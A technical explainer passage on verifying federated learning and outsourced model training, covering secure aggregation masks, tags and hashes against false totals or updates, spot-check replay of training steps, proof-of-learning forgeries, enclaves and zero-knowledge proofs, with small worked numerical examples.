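If C loses its connection before sending anything, the company has only 6 + 53 = 59, which still contains the masks 64 and 77. To prepare for this, each hospital splits its private Diffie-Hellman key into Shamir shares at the start of the round and gives the shares to the other hospitals. With the shares from A and B, the company can recover C's key and recompute both masks. It then gets 59 − 64 − 77 = −82, which is 19 modulo 101, the sum of A's and B's updates.

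But C's message may only be late. If 81 arrives after the company has recovered C's key, the company can add 64 and 77 to it and get C's update, 20. Each hospital therefore adds a second mask generated from its own random seed, and splits that seed into shares too. If C's second mask is 45, C sends 25 instead of 81, and the late message gives the company only 65, which is 20 + 45. The other hospitals release shares of C's seed if C's update arrived and shares of C's key if it didn't, but never both.

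### A total that the company made up

Masks don't stop the company from learning that the total is 39 and announcing 50. A has only its own value, 12, so it can't detect the false total. According to Zhou (2026), in *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning*, a company might do this to save computing time, plant a hidden behaviour in the model, or craft a total that helps it extract private information.

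Zhou's scheme detects false totals with tags that add up the same way the updates do. The hospitals share a secret key with one random number per weight. Each hospital multiplies every number in its update by the matching key number and adds the products to get its tag. With two weights and the key (5, 8), the tags are as follows.

| | Update | Tag modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|
| A | (12, 3) | 84 |
| B | (7, 10) | 14 |
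| C | (20, 5) | 39 |
| total | (39, 18) | 36 |

The three tags add up to 137, which is 36 modulo 101. The tag of the total, (39, 18), is 39 × 5 + 18 × 8 = 339, which is also 36 modulo 101. If the company announces a false total of (40, 18), it needs a tag of 41. Without the key, the company can only guess how much to change the tag.

Zhou divides the work between two servers so that neither can read the updates, their tags or the total. The tag is a single number, whatever the size of the model. For a model with 20,000 weights, a hospital needed 18 milliseconds for its own computation and 9.5 milliseconds to check the total.

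However, every hospital knows the key, so the company needs only one accomplice. If the key is (5, 8), the company can add 8 to the first weight and subtract 5 from the second. The false total (47, 13) has the tag 47 × 5 + 13 × 8 = 339, which still reduces to 36. Zhou assumes that the hospitals follow the protocol and excludes this attack, pointing out that an accomplice could also just submit a false update. *VFL* (2020), an earlier scheme for industrial sensors, similarly relies on constants that the server must not learn.

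### Hashes that add up

A homomorphic hash allows the same check without a secret key. For two weights x₁ and x₂, the hash could be 2^x₁ × 3^x₂ modulo 23. Three hospitals with the updates (2, 1), (1, 3) and (3, 2) publish the hashes 12, 8 and 3. The total is (6, 6), whose hash is 12. The product of the three hashes is 288, which is also 12 modulo 23. Everyone, including the company, can check that the two values match, and an accomplice has no key to give away.

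The security depends on nobody knowing how the two bases are related. Modulo 23, 3 equals 2⁸, so the company can add 8 to the first weight and subtract 1 from the second, and the false total (14, 5) still hashes to 12. As with Diffie-Hellman, finding the exponent that relates the two bases is infeasible when the numbers are long enough.

*VerifyNet*, which introduced verifiable aggregation with masks, required the server to return a proof with each total. Its hash function used a key, and *Enhanced Security Verifiable Secure Aggregation Scheme in Federated Learning* later showed experimentally that VerifyNet tolerates little collusion and that a server can get past the check by replaying and combining old messages. A successor, VeriFL, reduced the traffic by having each client commit to the hash of its update instead of the whole update (*Towards Verifiable Federated Learning*, 2022).

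Hashes can also leak the updates. VeriFL's hash uses no randomness, so if an update has only a few possible values, anyone can hash each one and find the match, as with the bare hash of the label "malignant". Guo, one of VeriFL's designers, acknowledged this flaw in *Fixing Issues and Achieving Maliciously Secure Verifiable Aggregation in "VeriFL"* (2022). *VerSA* describes an attack on the verification step of an earlier scheme that recovered 98% of the encrypted local models within 21 hours.

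Guo repaired VeriFL by changing what the hospitals hash and when they remove the masks:

1. Each hospital commits to the secrets that generate its masks.
2. It sends its masked update and a signed hash of the masked update.
3. The company publishes the sum of the masked updates and passes on the hashes.
4. Only then do the hospitals reveal what is needed to remove the masks from the sum.
5. In a separate step afterwards, they check the masked sum against the hashes, so they may receive a false total before they detect it.

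The published hashes now reveal nothing about the updates, and nobody can choose an input after seeing the result. If it takes 7 of 10 hospitals to recover a secret, the repaired protocol also withstands a company that colludes with up to three of them. Any two groups of seven share at least four members, so at least one honest hospital belongs to both and won't support two different versions of the same round.

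### Different keys for different hospitals

Hospitals in federated learning usually have no direct connection and get each other's public keys from the company. The company can therefore give A a key it made itself and claim it is B's, as in the earlier Diffie-Hellman attack. The company then knows the mask that A believes it shares with B. If the company replaces all the keys A receives, it can remove all of A's pairwise masks.

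In the key-sharing round of *EIFL* (2026), each client checks that the server's list contains enough participants and that all their keys differ. This catches a server that lists the same false key several times, but not one that makes a new false key for each entry. Guo has every hospital sign its keys, and the others verify the signatures with public keys from a trusted registry.

*Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (Rajabi and Toorani, 2026) uses a Merkle tree to check the keys that the company distributes. After the hospitals have registered their keys, the company commits to the list with a Merkle root. When it later sends a hospital another participant's key, it must include a proof that the key belongs to the tree. If the proof is invalid, the hospital aborts. With 70 participants, each proof takes about seven hashes. The method assumes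 that registration is honest. All hospitals also need the same root, because otherwise the company could build a separate tree for each of them.

The company can also lie about who dropped out. In the setting with 10 clients, each client splits its secrets among five neighbours, and any three can recover them. Recovering both of client C's secrets would take six shares, and five honest neighbours release only one each. But if one neighbour is an accomplice and releases both, the company can get three shares of each secret by telling two of the other neighbours that C is present and the remaining two that C has dropped out. To counter this, the stricter version of the protocol has clients sign messages confirming who took part, and each client releases its shares only after enough neighbours have acknowledged its own participation.

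Rajabi and Toorani detect false totals by adding a notary, who collects five linear tags from each client and publishes the sums of the tags. They simulated 100 rounds of training a small network, with about 60,000 weights, to tell normal EEG recordings from abnormal ones. The table gives the aggregation time and the protocol's traffic over all the rounds.

| Protection | Time, 10 clients | Time, 70 clients | Traffic, 10 clients | Traffic, 70 clients |
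|---|---|---|---|---|
| masks only | 8.7 seconds | 49 seconds | 248 MB | 1.77 GB |
| masks, committed keys and signatures | 26 seconds | 76 seconds | 257 MB | 2.00 GB |
| the same, with a notary | 50 seconds | 202 seconds | 501 MB | 3.72 GB |

Committing to the keys and signing messages adds only 4% to 13% to the traffic. The notary nearly doubles the traffic, although the tags are tiny. Almost all of the increase matches the size of the unmasked total, about 240 kilobytes, which the server sends to every client for checking. A client could compute the new model by adding this total to the old one, so in principle the server wouldn't have to send the new model too.

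With 70 clients, the whole run took 5.0 hours without masks and 7.8 to 7.9 hours with them, whichever checks were on. Aggregation accounts for only a few minutes of the difference. Much of the rest probably comes from passing extra messages through the simulator, which ran on a single computer. Each 70-client figure comes from one run.

The notary's check has two gaps. The notary publishes the random numbers for the tags before the server announces the total, so the server can look for a change that leaves all five tags the same, as with (47, 13) above. With 60,000 weights and only five tags, many such changes exist. Publishing the random numbers only after the server has committed to its total would prevent this. The notary also gets the list of contributors from the server, so if the server leaves a hospital out of both the list and the total, the tags still match. Rajabi and Toorani suggest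 giving hospitals signed receipts to pass on to the notary. Their experiments measured only the overhead of these defences and did not include a dishonest server.

### When a hospital sends a false update

Masks also make it harder to notice a hospital that cheats. If C wants the total to be 90 and guesses that the others will add up to about 19, it sends 71 instead of 20. According to *Perfect Privacy for Discriminator-Based Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning* (Xia, Hofmeister and colleagues, 2025), a single participant can take complete control of plain averaging this way.

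LoByITFL relies on a trusted third party that acts only before training. The third party gives the hospitals shares of random numbers and multiplication triples, each with a one-time MAC tag, and gives the company the MAC keys. During training, a hospital broadcasts its update minus a random vector whose shares the other hospitals already hold. Each of them adds its share of the vector to the broadcast value to get a tagged share of the update.

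The tags can be added because they all use the same α, though each has its own β. With α = 17 and arithmetic modulo 101, the share 20 has the tag 77 under β = 40, and the share 25 has the tag 33 under β = 12. A hospital that adds the two shares reports 45, with the tag 77 + 33 = 110, which reduces to 9. The company computes 17 × 45 + 40 + 12 = 817, which also reduces to 9. To pass the check with a total of 46, the hospital would have to add α to the tag, but it doesn't know α. The company excludes a hospital whose tag fails and continues without it, whereas SPDZ would abort.

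The hospitals use their shares to compute two checks on each update:

- **Length.** Every update must have length 1, counting it as an arrow with one coordinate per weight. This rules out C's trick of sending a huge number.
- **Direction.** The company trains on a small clean dataset, 100 samples in the experiments, and broadcasts its own update. An update that points the same way gets a weight of 1.23 in the average, one at right angles 0.014, and one in the opposite direction −0.08.

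The weight is a polynomial of degree 3 in the cosine of the angle, since the hospitals can multiply shares easily but not compare them. The company learns the weighted average but not the individual weights.

Using a third party greatly reduces communication. Each hospital's traffic grows in proportion to the number of hospitals in LoByITFL, which uses a third party, but at least with the cube of that number in ByITFL, which does not. ByITFL also tolerates less collusion. With 40 hospitals, 10 of them cheating and none dropping out, LoByITFL keeps updates private even if 29 hospitals pool what they know, while ByITFL does so only if at most three do.

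In return, the hospitals must trust the third party not to listen in later, because it chose the random vectors and could unmask every update. They must also trust the company to follow the protocol, so LoByITFL addresses false updates but not false totals. The company holds all the MAC keys, and a hospital that got them could forge tags.

### Shares that do not fit together

Without a third party, each hospital has to split its own update into shares, and a cheating hospital can hand out shares that don't lie on one line. A and B would then recover a different value than B and C would. In verifiable secret sharing, the hospital also has to commit to the line, so the others can check that their shares lie on it.

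Suppose a hospital shares the secret 4 using the line 4 + 3x modulo 11. The shares for x = 1, 2 and 3 are 7, 10 and 2. The hospital publishes commitments to the two coefficients, 2⁴ = 16 and 2³ = 8 modulo 23. The holder of the second share computes 2¹⁰ and compares it with 16 × 8². Both equal 12 modulo 23, so the holder accepts the share. If the holder had received a false share of 9, it would have computed 2⁹, which is 6 modulo 23, and rejected the share.

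This check compares a share only with the commitments that came with it. *EByFTVeS* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a dishonest participant can give different people different commitments, each with matching shares, and every check will pass. This is the same trick as showing hospitals different public keys. Posting all commitments on a shared ledger prevents it, as long as fewer than a third of the participants are dishonest.

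However, a ledger lets a dishonest participant wait for the others to post first. In the attack that Li and colleagues describe, the participant reads the others' shares, reconstructs their updates, and designs a harmful update that just passes the test for similar direction. It then posts this update with correct shares and commitments. To prevent this, Li and colleagues encrypt each share for its recipient and count only shares posted within a fixed period. A participant can still submit a harmful update that it prepared without seeing the others' updates.

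### Checks by two servers

*AlphaFL* (Jiang, Zarezadeh and colleagues, 2025) has two servers check the updates using the divided key of SPDZ2k. Each client splits its update between the servers, which compute its length without reading it. An update that is too long counts as zero, and neither server learns which updates failed. The servers check the MAC tags before releasing the total, so the design addresses both false updates and false totals.

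The difficult part is tagging the updates. In the faster version, the client gets both halves of the MAC key and computes the tags itself. This is safe if only clients cheat or only one server cheats, but not if a client and a server work together, because the client could give the server the key. The slower version keeps the key from the client. With 40 clients and 100,000 weights, each aggregation took 7 seconds and 3.1 gigabytes in the faster version and 111 seconds and 129 gigabytes in the slower one, not counting preparation.

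Both versions of AlphaFL are still much faster than RoFL, a single-server system in which clients prove cryptographically that their updates are within bounds. With four clients and 62,000 weights, RoFL took 31 minutes, while the AlphaFL versions took 0.6 and 7.8 seconds. But RoFL sent the least data, 68 megabytes compared with 200 megabytes and 8.2 gigabytes for the two versions of AlphaFL.

Other designs use commitments to stop one server from deceiving the other. In *TAPAS* (2026), a commitment prevents the second server from forging the sum. In *PRoVeFL* (2026), each server checks the other's work when they filter out suspicious updates, and an honest server that finds an error withholds its share of the decryption, so nobody can accept the result. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) covers both dishonest clients and a dishonest aggregator, but the aggregator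 can read every update. It also notes that schemes combining secrecy with filtering rarely address an aggregator that manipulates the filtered result.

### What a valid update leaves open

Cryptographic checks can show that an update has the right length and that nobody changed it after the hospital entered it, but not which scans produced it, or whether any did. For example, the linear model described earlier changes each weight by −η(s − y)xₖ for every scan. If all the weights start at zero, every score s is zero, so a benign scan, labelled 0, adds nothing to the first update. A hospital that adds up these changes over a thousand malignant scans sends the same first update whether it also used ten thousand benign scans or none.

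A hospital can also train correctly on false labels, and limits on the length of updates don't reliably stop such attacks. Jiang and colleagues cite work showing that attackers can make a model misclassify rare inputs while staying within the limits, and can prolong the effect by periodically weakening the attack.

Xia and colleagues tested their check of length and direction with 10 dishonest clients out of 40. In one attack, the dishonest clients made the model give a wrong answer of their choice for 67% to 99.9% of the pictures they targeted, depending on the dataset, while overall accuracy stayed close to normal. FLTrust, the unencrypted method that the scheme adapts, did about as badly, so the weakness comes from judging updates by their direction, not from the cryptography. Another attack, which used small coordinated changes, cut accuracy on a set of clothing pictures from 88.6% to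 about 30%.

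## Can secret spot checks catch a trainer who changes samples or steps?

Both a valid update and a working model can come from the wrong scans. When the hospital hands its scans to a single company, the most direct way to check what the company did with them is to repeat the work. Each training step is a fixed calculation, so a second computer that starts with the same weights, batch and random numbers should arrive at almost the same new weights. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing power as the hospital wanted to rent. The hospital therefore repeats only some steps and doesn't tell the company in advance which ones, so the audit schedule serves as a checker-held key.

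### Replaying part of a run

The company has to commit to its results before it learns what the hospital will check:

1. The hospital and the company agree on the training program, the starting model, the Merkle root of the scans and a random seed that fixes the order of the batches.
2. The company trains the model and saves a checkpoint at regular intervals. Each checkpoint contains the weights and any running averages that the training method keeps between steps.
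3. The company sends the hospital a Merkle root of all the checkpoints.
4. The hospital draws some of the intervals at random.
5. For each of these, the company hands over the checkpoints at both ends, with their Merkle proofs. The hospital starts from the first, repeats the steps on its own copy of the scans, and compares the result with the second.

If the training took a month, repeating 1% of it on the same hardware would take about seven hours.

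The hospital also compares hashes to confirm that each interval starts where the previous one ended and that the last checkpoint is the model it received. Without these checks, *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) points out, a trainer could commit to pieces of an honest run and submit a different model.

### The odds of catching altered steps

Suppose the hospital decides separately for each step, with probability q, whether to repeat it. An altered step escapes with probability 1 − q. If the company alters k steps, all of them escape with probability (1 − q)^k, so the hospital catches the company with probability

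1 − (1 − q)^k

| Altered steps | 1% of steps checked | 5% checked | 10% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 41% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% | 99.5% |
| 250 | 92% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

The hospital will almost certainly catch a company that skips half of a long run to save money, but it will probably miss one that alters five steps. To catch five altered steps 95% of the time, it would have to repeat 45% of the training.

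The number of steps an attack needs depends partly on who chooses the batches. Suppose the company changes 48 labels, as in Dahme's experiment with trucks, and trains for five passes over a million scans in batches of 32. If the agreed seed scatters the 48 scans, they almost always fall into different batches. That makes about 240 altered steps, and a 1% check catches the company 91% of the time. If the company can choose the order, it can pack the 48 scans into two batches, which reduces the altered steps to ten and the hospital's chance of catching it to 10%. The company could also leave the scans alone and edit the weights between two steps. This counts as one altered step, so a 1% check catches it 1% of the time.

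Nguyen and colleagues measured how often false runs passed spot checks, using small networks whose trainer had made up part of the run. They repeated ten randomly chosen segments of 50 steps each. When the trainer had made up 10% of the run, the formula predicted that at most 35% of the false runs would pass, and between 31% and 49% did, depending on the type of network. When it had made up 30%, only 2% to 4% passed. They also tried to detect false runs from gradient statistics, without repeating any steps. The trainer had copied these statistics from the genuine part of its run, and the detectors did little better than chance.

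Storing the weights after every step takes a lot of space, so many systems check whole intervals of steps. The hospital is just as likely to draw an interval with one altered step as one with 2,000. If it draws 5% of the intervals, a company that tampers with only one interval escapes 95% of the time, even if it alters every step in it. If the hospital checked 5% of individual steps instead, it would almost certainly check at least one of 2,000 altered steps.

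The draws must also stay secret until the trainer has committed to everything they could cover. In one version of SciCheck, the verifier gradually reveals a fixed number of draws during training. Once the trainer has seen them all, it can fabricate the rest of the run without being caught. A separate coin toss for each segment avoids this, because the trainer can't predict future tosses from past ones.

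### Why an honest rerun gives different numbers

Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01. Graphics processors split long sums among thousands of threads, and different processor models split them differently. The hospital's rerun therefore won't exactly match the company's checkpoint even if both are honest, and the gap can grow with the number of steps.

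An exact match is possible if the trainer records how it rounded. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) calculated in *OVIG* that this would add almost five times as much computation as their own method and require more than 1,000 times as much storage.

Most checkers instead accept any result within a tolerance. A strict tolerance rejects honest runs, and a generous one gives the company room to cheat. Suppose each step may deviate by up to 1% of a normal step's size. Rounding errors in an honest run point in different directions and largely cancel out, but a cheating company can push every deviation the same way. Over 10,000 steps, it can move the model as far as 100 normal steps would and still pass every check.

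SciCheck's verifier sets the tolerance by repeating segments of its own training run. On one type of image network, the results varied so much that the tolerance ranged from 5% to 84% of the distance the weights moved in a segment. As a result, one false run passed. The verifier had drawn a segment that the trainer had only partly computed, but the 58% error was within the 65% tolerance.

### Proof-of-learning and the forged logs

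Tolerances also undermined an influential early scheme. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) had the trainer log the model's weights at intervals, along with the batches used, so that a verifier could repeat any of the steps. They intended the log for checking hired workers and for settling disputes over stolen models, since only the real trainer should have it. They argued that forging a log would take at least as much computation as honest training, because working backwards from a finished model is no easier than training forwards.

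Later that year, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) showed how to forge a log with much less computation. The forger starts with the finished model and picks a series of checkpoints leading up to it, with each gap smaller than the tolerance. It then adjusts the training images until training on them barely moves the weights. Suppose one weight goes from 0 to 1 in increments of 0.05, and the tolerance is 0.1. The verifier starts at 0.50, repeats the steps and ends at about 0.50. The log shows 0.55, and the difference of about 0.05 is within the tolerance, so the check passes.

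All seven designers of proof-of-learning then joined in attacking it. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) found that the earlier attack works only if the tolerance is large. On one set of photographs, it had relied on intervals of 100 steps and a tolerance of 10%, and it failed at 10 steps and 1%. But they also found new attacks that needed much less computation and worked in more settings.

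Fang and colleagues also criticised how the verifier chose which steps to check. To save time, it repeated only the largest updates in each pass, on the theory that forged logs contain unusually large jumps. A forger who knows this can include a few large, honest updates, and the verifier will check only those. They concluded that nobody can prove such a scheme secure without a better understanding of how deep learning arrives at a finished model.

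The hospital is in a better position than a court deciding who owns a model. It has the original scans, so a company can't substitute adjusted images. It can also choose its checks at random, though it still has to set a tolerance.

Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, reviewed the schemes that followed. They found that nobody had fixed the weakness in schemes that repeat training steps, and they also broke a scheme that relies only on statistics by slightly modifying a known attack. In their own proposal, the verifier constructs artificial training data that would lead from one claimed checkpoint to the next, trains new models on it and tests their accuracy. They argue that a forged record yields only poor data, so the verifier recognises the claimant whose record gives the most accurate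 models as the owner. This suits a dispute between rival claimants, but the hospital has only one trainer and no rival record to compare.

### Who repeats the steps

The systems from 2026 differ mainly in who or what checks the training. SciCheck relies on a second scientist and OVIG on a committee. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* puts the checker in an enclave next to an ordinary graphics processor. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) uses a program that runs on the trainer's own machine without special hardware.

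| System | Largest model tested | Share of the run repeated | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| enclave with ordinary GPU | language models with about 355 million parameters | 10% of steps | 4% to 15% more time |
| OVIG | language model with 4 billion parameters, of which 25 million are trained | 5% of intervals | 14% more computation |
| SciCheck | 500,000 parameters | ten segments | 1.5 to 2.3 times the computing time of one training run |
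| Training Witnesses | language model with 2.02 billion parameters | 1% of steps | up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |

SciCheck takes longer than repeating the training because its verifier first trains its own model for comparison. The spot check itself took less than 1.5 seconds. Nguyen and colleagues tested SciCheck without the tamper-proof ledger that its design requires.

### An enclave that keeps a running total

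The enclave system is for companies that have promised differential privacy, which limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one patient. The training program caps each patient's influence on a training step and adds random noise. The noise makes the model less accurate, so the company has a reason to leave it out or to forge gradients that counteract it.

At each step, the graphics processor averages the capped gradients and commits to the result. The enclave waits for this commitment before it secretly decides at random whether to check the step and releases the step's noise. If it selects the step, it queues the recomputation while training continues. The enclave issues a certificate only after every queued check has passed. Running the whole training inside the enclave would have taken eight to nine times as long as on the graphics processor alone. The overhead also depends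 on the network. On an image network whose checks required about 20 times as much computation, checking just 5% of the steps added 31% to the training time.

The enclave also limits how much cheating can fit inside the tolerance. It adds up the small differences it finds and aborts when the total exceeds a budget. When a difference is unusually large, it repeats the calculation with twice as many bits per number and accepts the step only if the more precise result is close enough. It aborts if too many steps need this second check. The company doesn't know which steps the enclave will check, so it can't confine its deviations to the unchecked ones. For the language models, the chance that a company hides more than the equivalent of about ten fully forged steps this way is at most 5%. The conversion into steps is an estimate from the researchers' experiments.

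The system is designed to tolerate fewer than 50 fully forged steps. In the researchers' tests, an attacker who used 50 steps to counteract the noise improved the model by less than one point on five of six tasks and by 2.3 points on the sixth. A company trying to improve its model this way would therefore gain little and run a high risk of getting caught. Planting a hidden fault might take fewer steps, however. The researchers calculate that, in the worst case, forged steps aimed at a single patient could weaken the promised privacy by a factor in the hundreds.

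### Comparing gradients instead of weights

In OVIG, the company posts its Merkle roots on a blockchain, and a later block supplies the randomness for the draws. Each committee member repeats the chosen intervals, then calculates the gradient at its own result and at the company's checkpoint, using the same batch. It checks how the differences are distributed because a single overall distance can hide a concentrated change. For example, if a million numbers each differ by 0.001, the overall distance is 1. If one of them differs by 0.5 instead, the distance rises only to about 1.12, although the largest difference is 500 times as big.

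Su and colleagues set the limits by running honest training on ten types of graphics processor and tripling the differences for safety. They then tested an attacker who knew the limits and tried to change chosen predictions as much as possible without exceeding them. With no check, the attacker changed 86% of the targeted predictions of the language model Qwen3-4B. Under OVIG's limits, the attacker changed none, even with checkpoints 2,000 steps apart. Under a single-distance check like the one in proof-of-learning, the attacker changed none when the verifier compared every step, but all when the checkpoints were 2,000 steps apart.

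An ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the attack. In a separate experiment, the attacker used 100 of 10,000 training steps to change one of an image network's predictions, and succeeded with all ten targets. The network's accuracy was 93.06%, compared with 93.14% after honest training.

OVIG can catch tampering only in the intervals that the committee opens. The 14% overhead is for a modelled run of a million steps in which the committee opens 25 of 500 intervals, so tampering within one interval would go undetected 95% of the time. Saving and checking individual steps would improve the odds of detection, but it would take almost 100 terabytes of storage instead of 50 gigabytes. At the same checking rate, the total computation would be 16 times that of the training alone.

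OVIG makes the company pay a deposit, which it loses if a check fails. The deposit is meant to deter cheating that the checks would miss. In the modelled run, about 500 dollars would deter a company that only wants to save computing costs. But by the same formula, each dollar the company earns from a successful deviation adds about 21 dollars to the necessary deposit. If somebody offered the company 100,000 dollars to sabotage a cancer model, the deposit would have to exceed two million dollars. The committee members also see the training data in the intervals they repeat, so a hospital would have to get permission to show them its scans or do the checking itself.

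### A checker on the trainer's own machine

With Training Witnesses, the company doesn't have to send checkpoints to a checker throughout the run. A program runs alongside the training and keeps a signed log:

1. Before each step, the program takes fingerprints of the batch, the weights and the rest of the training state. After the step, it takes new fingerprints of the weights and the state.
2. It hashes these together with the previous record and a secret. The result decides whether it checks the step, which happens 1% of the time.
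3. To check a step, it restores the earlier weights and repeats the calculation on the same machine, which avoids most rounding differences.
4. It signs the record with a key that it uses only once, and derives the next key from it.

The hospital needs only the log, the starting state and the finished model. It can also look up whether the company used a particular sample. An abandoned run counts as a failure, so the company can't keep restarting until it gets favourable draws. Liu and Sharma also limit the size of the training program, because a company could otherwise hide undeclared samples in it.

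Keeping the log made training a model with 2.02 billion parameters take at most 19% longer and use 11% more memory. Liu and Sharma measured this on two graphics processors over 100 million tokens (pieces of text), a small fraction of what full training would need.

The fingerprint of the weights is weaker than a hash. The program multiplies each row of weights by fixed random vectors and hashes the results. The vectors are public, and certain changes to the weights leave all the results the same. In a checked step, the program checks both the fingerprint and one randomly chosen weight. If the fingerprint keeps 20 numbers per row, a change that it misses must affect at least 21 weights. If the change affects only 21 of 2.02 billion weights, the chance that the random check catches it is about 1 in 100 million. The security proof therefore guarantees almost no protection against such a change.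 When Liu and Sharma tried to construct harmful changes for a smaller model, the fingerprint detected them, but they tested only one method of attack.

The design depends on keeping the keys inside the checking program secret. The company controls the machine and can inspect its memory, so Liu and Sharma obfuscate the code that handles the keys to make them hard to find. They assume that the company can't extract the keys, imitate the program, or change it without spoiling the log. If this assumption fails, the company can work out, before committing to a step, whether the program will check it, and tamper only with steps that won't be checked. It could also skip the training and sign an invented log. In either case, the detection formula would no longer apply, however many steps the company altered.

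There is little evidence for this assumption. Liu and Sharma gave the packaged program to an AI coding agent running the model Kimi K3 and asked it to produce a false log, but it had not succeeded after eight hours. They acknowledge that this was not a full security audit, and a company could spend months on the same problem. Hiding keys in software also has a discouraging history. They cite a 2003 paper on concealing a key inside an AES program, but other cryptographers showed in 2004 how to extract the key from that design. Another weakness is that part of the checker shares a Python interpreter with the company's own code, and Liu and Sharma call their protection there "best-effort".

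Liu and Sharma's security proofs assume a stronger arrangement, in which the checking program also produces a cryptographic proof that it ran correctly. That proof would cover only the small checking program, not the training. They measured the 19% overhead on the obfuscated version, which they chose because it is faster, and they give no timings for the stronger one.

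## Can a trainer prove the result without showing the samples?

Anyone who repeats a training step needs the scans used in it. The hospital has them, but a second hospital that wants to buy the finished model does not, and the terms of patient consent may forbid sending it copies. The company can instead supply a proof that it trained the model correctly, which others can check without seeing the scans.

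Garg, Goel and colleagues formally defined this idea in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*. The company publishes commitments to the dataset and the model, then proves that running the declared training algorithm on the dataset produces the model. An honest company can always produce a proof that passes, a false claim has only a negligible chance of passing, and the checker learns nothing else about the scans or the weights.

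The definition doesn't cover where the dataset came from, so the hospital has to sign the same commitment that the company uses in its proof. Otherwise, the company could train on altered scans and still produce a valid proof. The declared algorithm should also include the random seed that fixes the order of the batches, because a company that can choose the order can pick a harmful one and its proof will still be valid.

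### A proof that convinces one checker

Some proofs rely on a key that only the checker holds. They use the tag from the common-key scheme, t = αx + β, but split its parts differently. The company holds each value x and its tag t, while the checker holds one α for all values and a separate β for each.

The company and the checker set this up by running a protocol called vector oblivious linear evaluation (VOLE). It gives the company a list of random numbers with their tags and gives the checker the matching keys, and neither side sees the other's numbers. Suppose one of the random numbers is 50. With α = 17 and β = 84, its tag is 17 × 50 + 84 = 934, which is 25 modulo 101.

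To enter the value 19, the company sends the difference 19 − 50 = −31. The checker changes β to 84 + 17 × 31 = 611, which reduces to 5. The old tag now fits the new value, because 17 × 19 + 5 = 328, which also reduces to 25. As in SPDZ, the random number hides the value.

Suppose the company has entered three values this way and wants to prove that the third is the product of the other two. The correct product is 20 × 6 = 120, or 19 modulo 101.

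| | Value (company) | Tag (company) | β (checker) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 20 | 77 | 40 |
| x₂ | 6 | 13 | 12 |
| x₃ | 19 | 25 | 5 |

Each β equals its tag minus α times its value. Substituting this gives

β₁β₂ + αβ₃ = t₁t₂ + α(t₃ − x₁t₂ − x₂t₁) + α²(x₁x₂ − x₃)

The checker can compute the left-hand side: 40 × 12 + 17 × 5 = 565, which is 60 modulo 101. If the product is correct, the last term on the right-hand side is zero, and the company knows everything else there except α. It sends t₁t₂ = 92 and the value of the first bracket, 10. The checker computes 92 + 17 × 10 = 262, which is also 60 modulo 101, and accepts.

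If the company enters 20 as the product instead of 19, the checker's β₃ becomes 89 and the left-hand side becomes 74. The α² term no longer cancels, so the two numbers the company sends can pass only if α solves a quadratic equation. That equation has at most two solutions, so the company succeeds with probability at most 2/101, or 2/p in general. SPDZ's batch check has the same limit.

The checker could learn something about the scans from the numbers 92 and 10, so the company first masks them with another random tagged number. The parties can check many multiplications at once by testing a random combination of them, as in SPDZ. But the company must still send a number for every product it enters, so the traffic grows with the length of the training.

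Anyone who knows α and the βs can make up numbers that pass the check even when the claimed product is false. A record of the exchange therefore proves nothing to outsiders, and the company has to repeat the proof for every new checker. A buyer who relies on a regulator's check must also trust the regulator not to give α to the company.

### A proof that anyone can check

In a publicly verifiable proof, the company commits to the values in its computation and then answers random questions about them. The questions come from a hash of the commitments, so the company can't know them before it commits, and checkers don't need a secret. A dishonest company can keep changing its commitments until it gets questions that don't expose the cheating, so each attempt's chance of success has to be so small that even an enormous number of attempts would almost certainly fail.

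Many of these proofs use sum-check, a method for confirming a total without adding up all the numbers. Suppose the company claims that 3, 5, 2 and 7 add up to 17. It commits to the function f(a, b) = 3 − a + 2b + 3ab, which takes these four values when a and b are each 0 or 1.

1. The company sends g(a) = f(a, 0) + f(a, 1) = 8 + a. The checker confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 8 + 9 = 17.
2. The first random question is a = 10. Since g(10) = 18, the company must now show that f(10, 0) + f(10, 1) = 18. It sends h(b) = f(10, b) = 32b − 7, and the checker confirms that −7 + 25 = 18.
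3. The second random question is b = 3, and h(3) = 89. The company opens its commitment at the point (10, 3), which also gives 89.

To claim a total of 18, the company would have to send a false function in the first step, such as 8 + 2a. At a = 10 this gives 28, while the true function gives 18, so the company must then defend another false claim. The opening at the end exposes it unless a random question lands on a point where the false and true functions agree. Checking the total of a million numbers takes only 20 rounds.

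| | Keyed proof | Publicly verifiable proof |
|---|---|---|
| who can check it | one checker, who has to take part | anyone, at any time |
| company's computing time | lower | higher |
| amount of data | grows with the computation | can be a few megabytes for any length of training |
| trusted setup | none | some schemes need one, as Arc does; schemes built only on hashes don't |

### Early systems proved only part of the training

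*VeriML* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2019) combines publicly verifiable proofs with spot checks. A company trains a model on a customer's data, and the customer shouldn't see the model before paying for it. The company sends the customer a short identifier of the weights after every step. The customer then picks some steps at random, and the company proves that it carried them out correctly without revealing the weights. If the company skipped 30% of the steps, ten checks would detect this with a probability of 97%.

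For a small network that recognises handwritten digits, proving one training step on 32 images took 12 seconds. Checking the proof took about one second, twice as long as running the step in the same software. The customer therefore saves time only by checking very few steps.

The company could alter the weights between two steps, and each step would still pass its check. Each identifier is a hash of a weighted sum of the weights, and the company knows the coefficients because it computes the identifiers. It could therefore change two weights so that the sum, and so the identifier, stays the same, as with the false total (47, 13) in federated learning.

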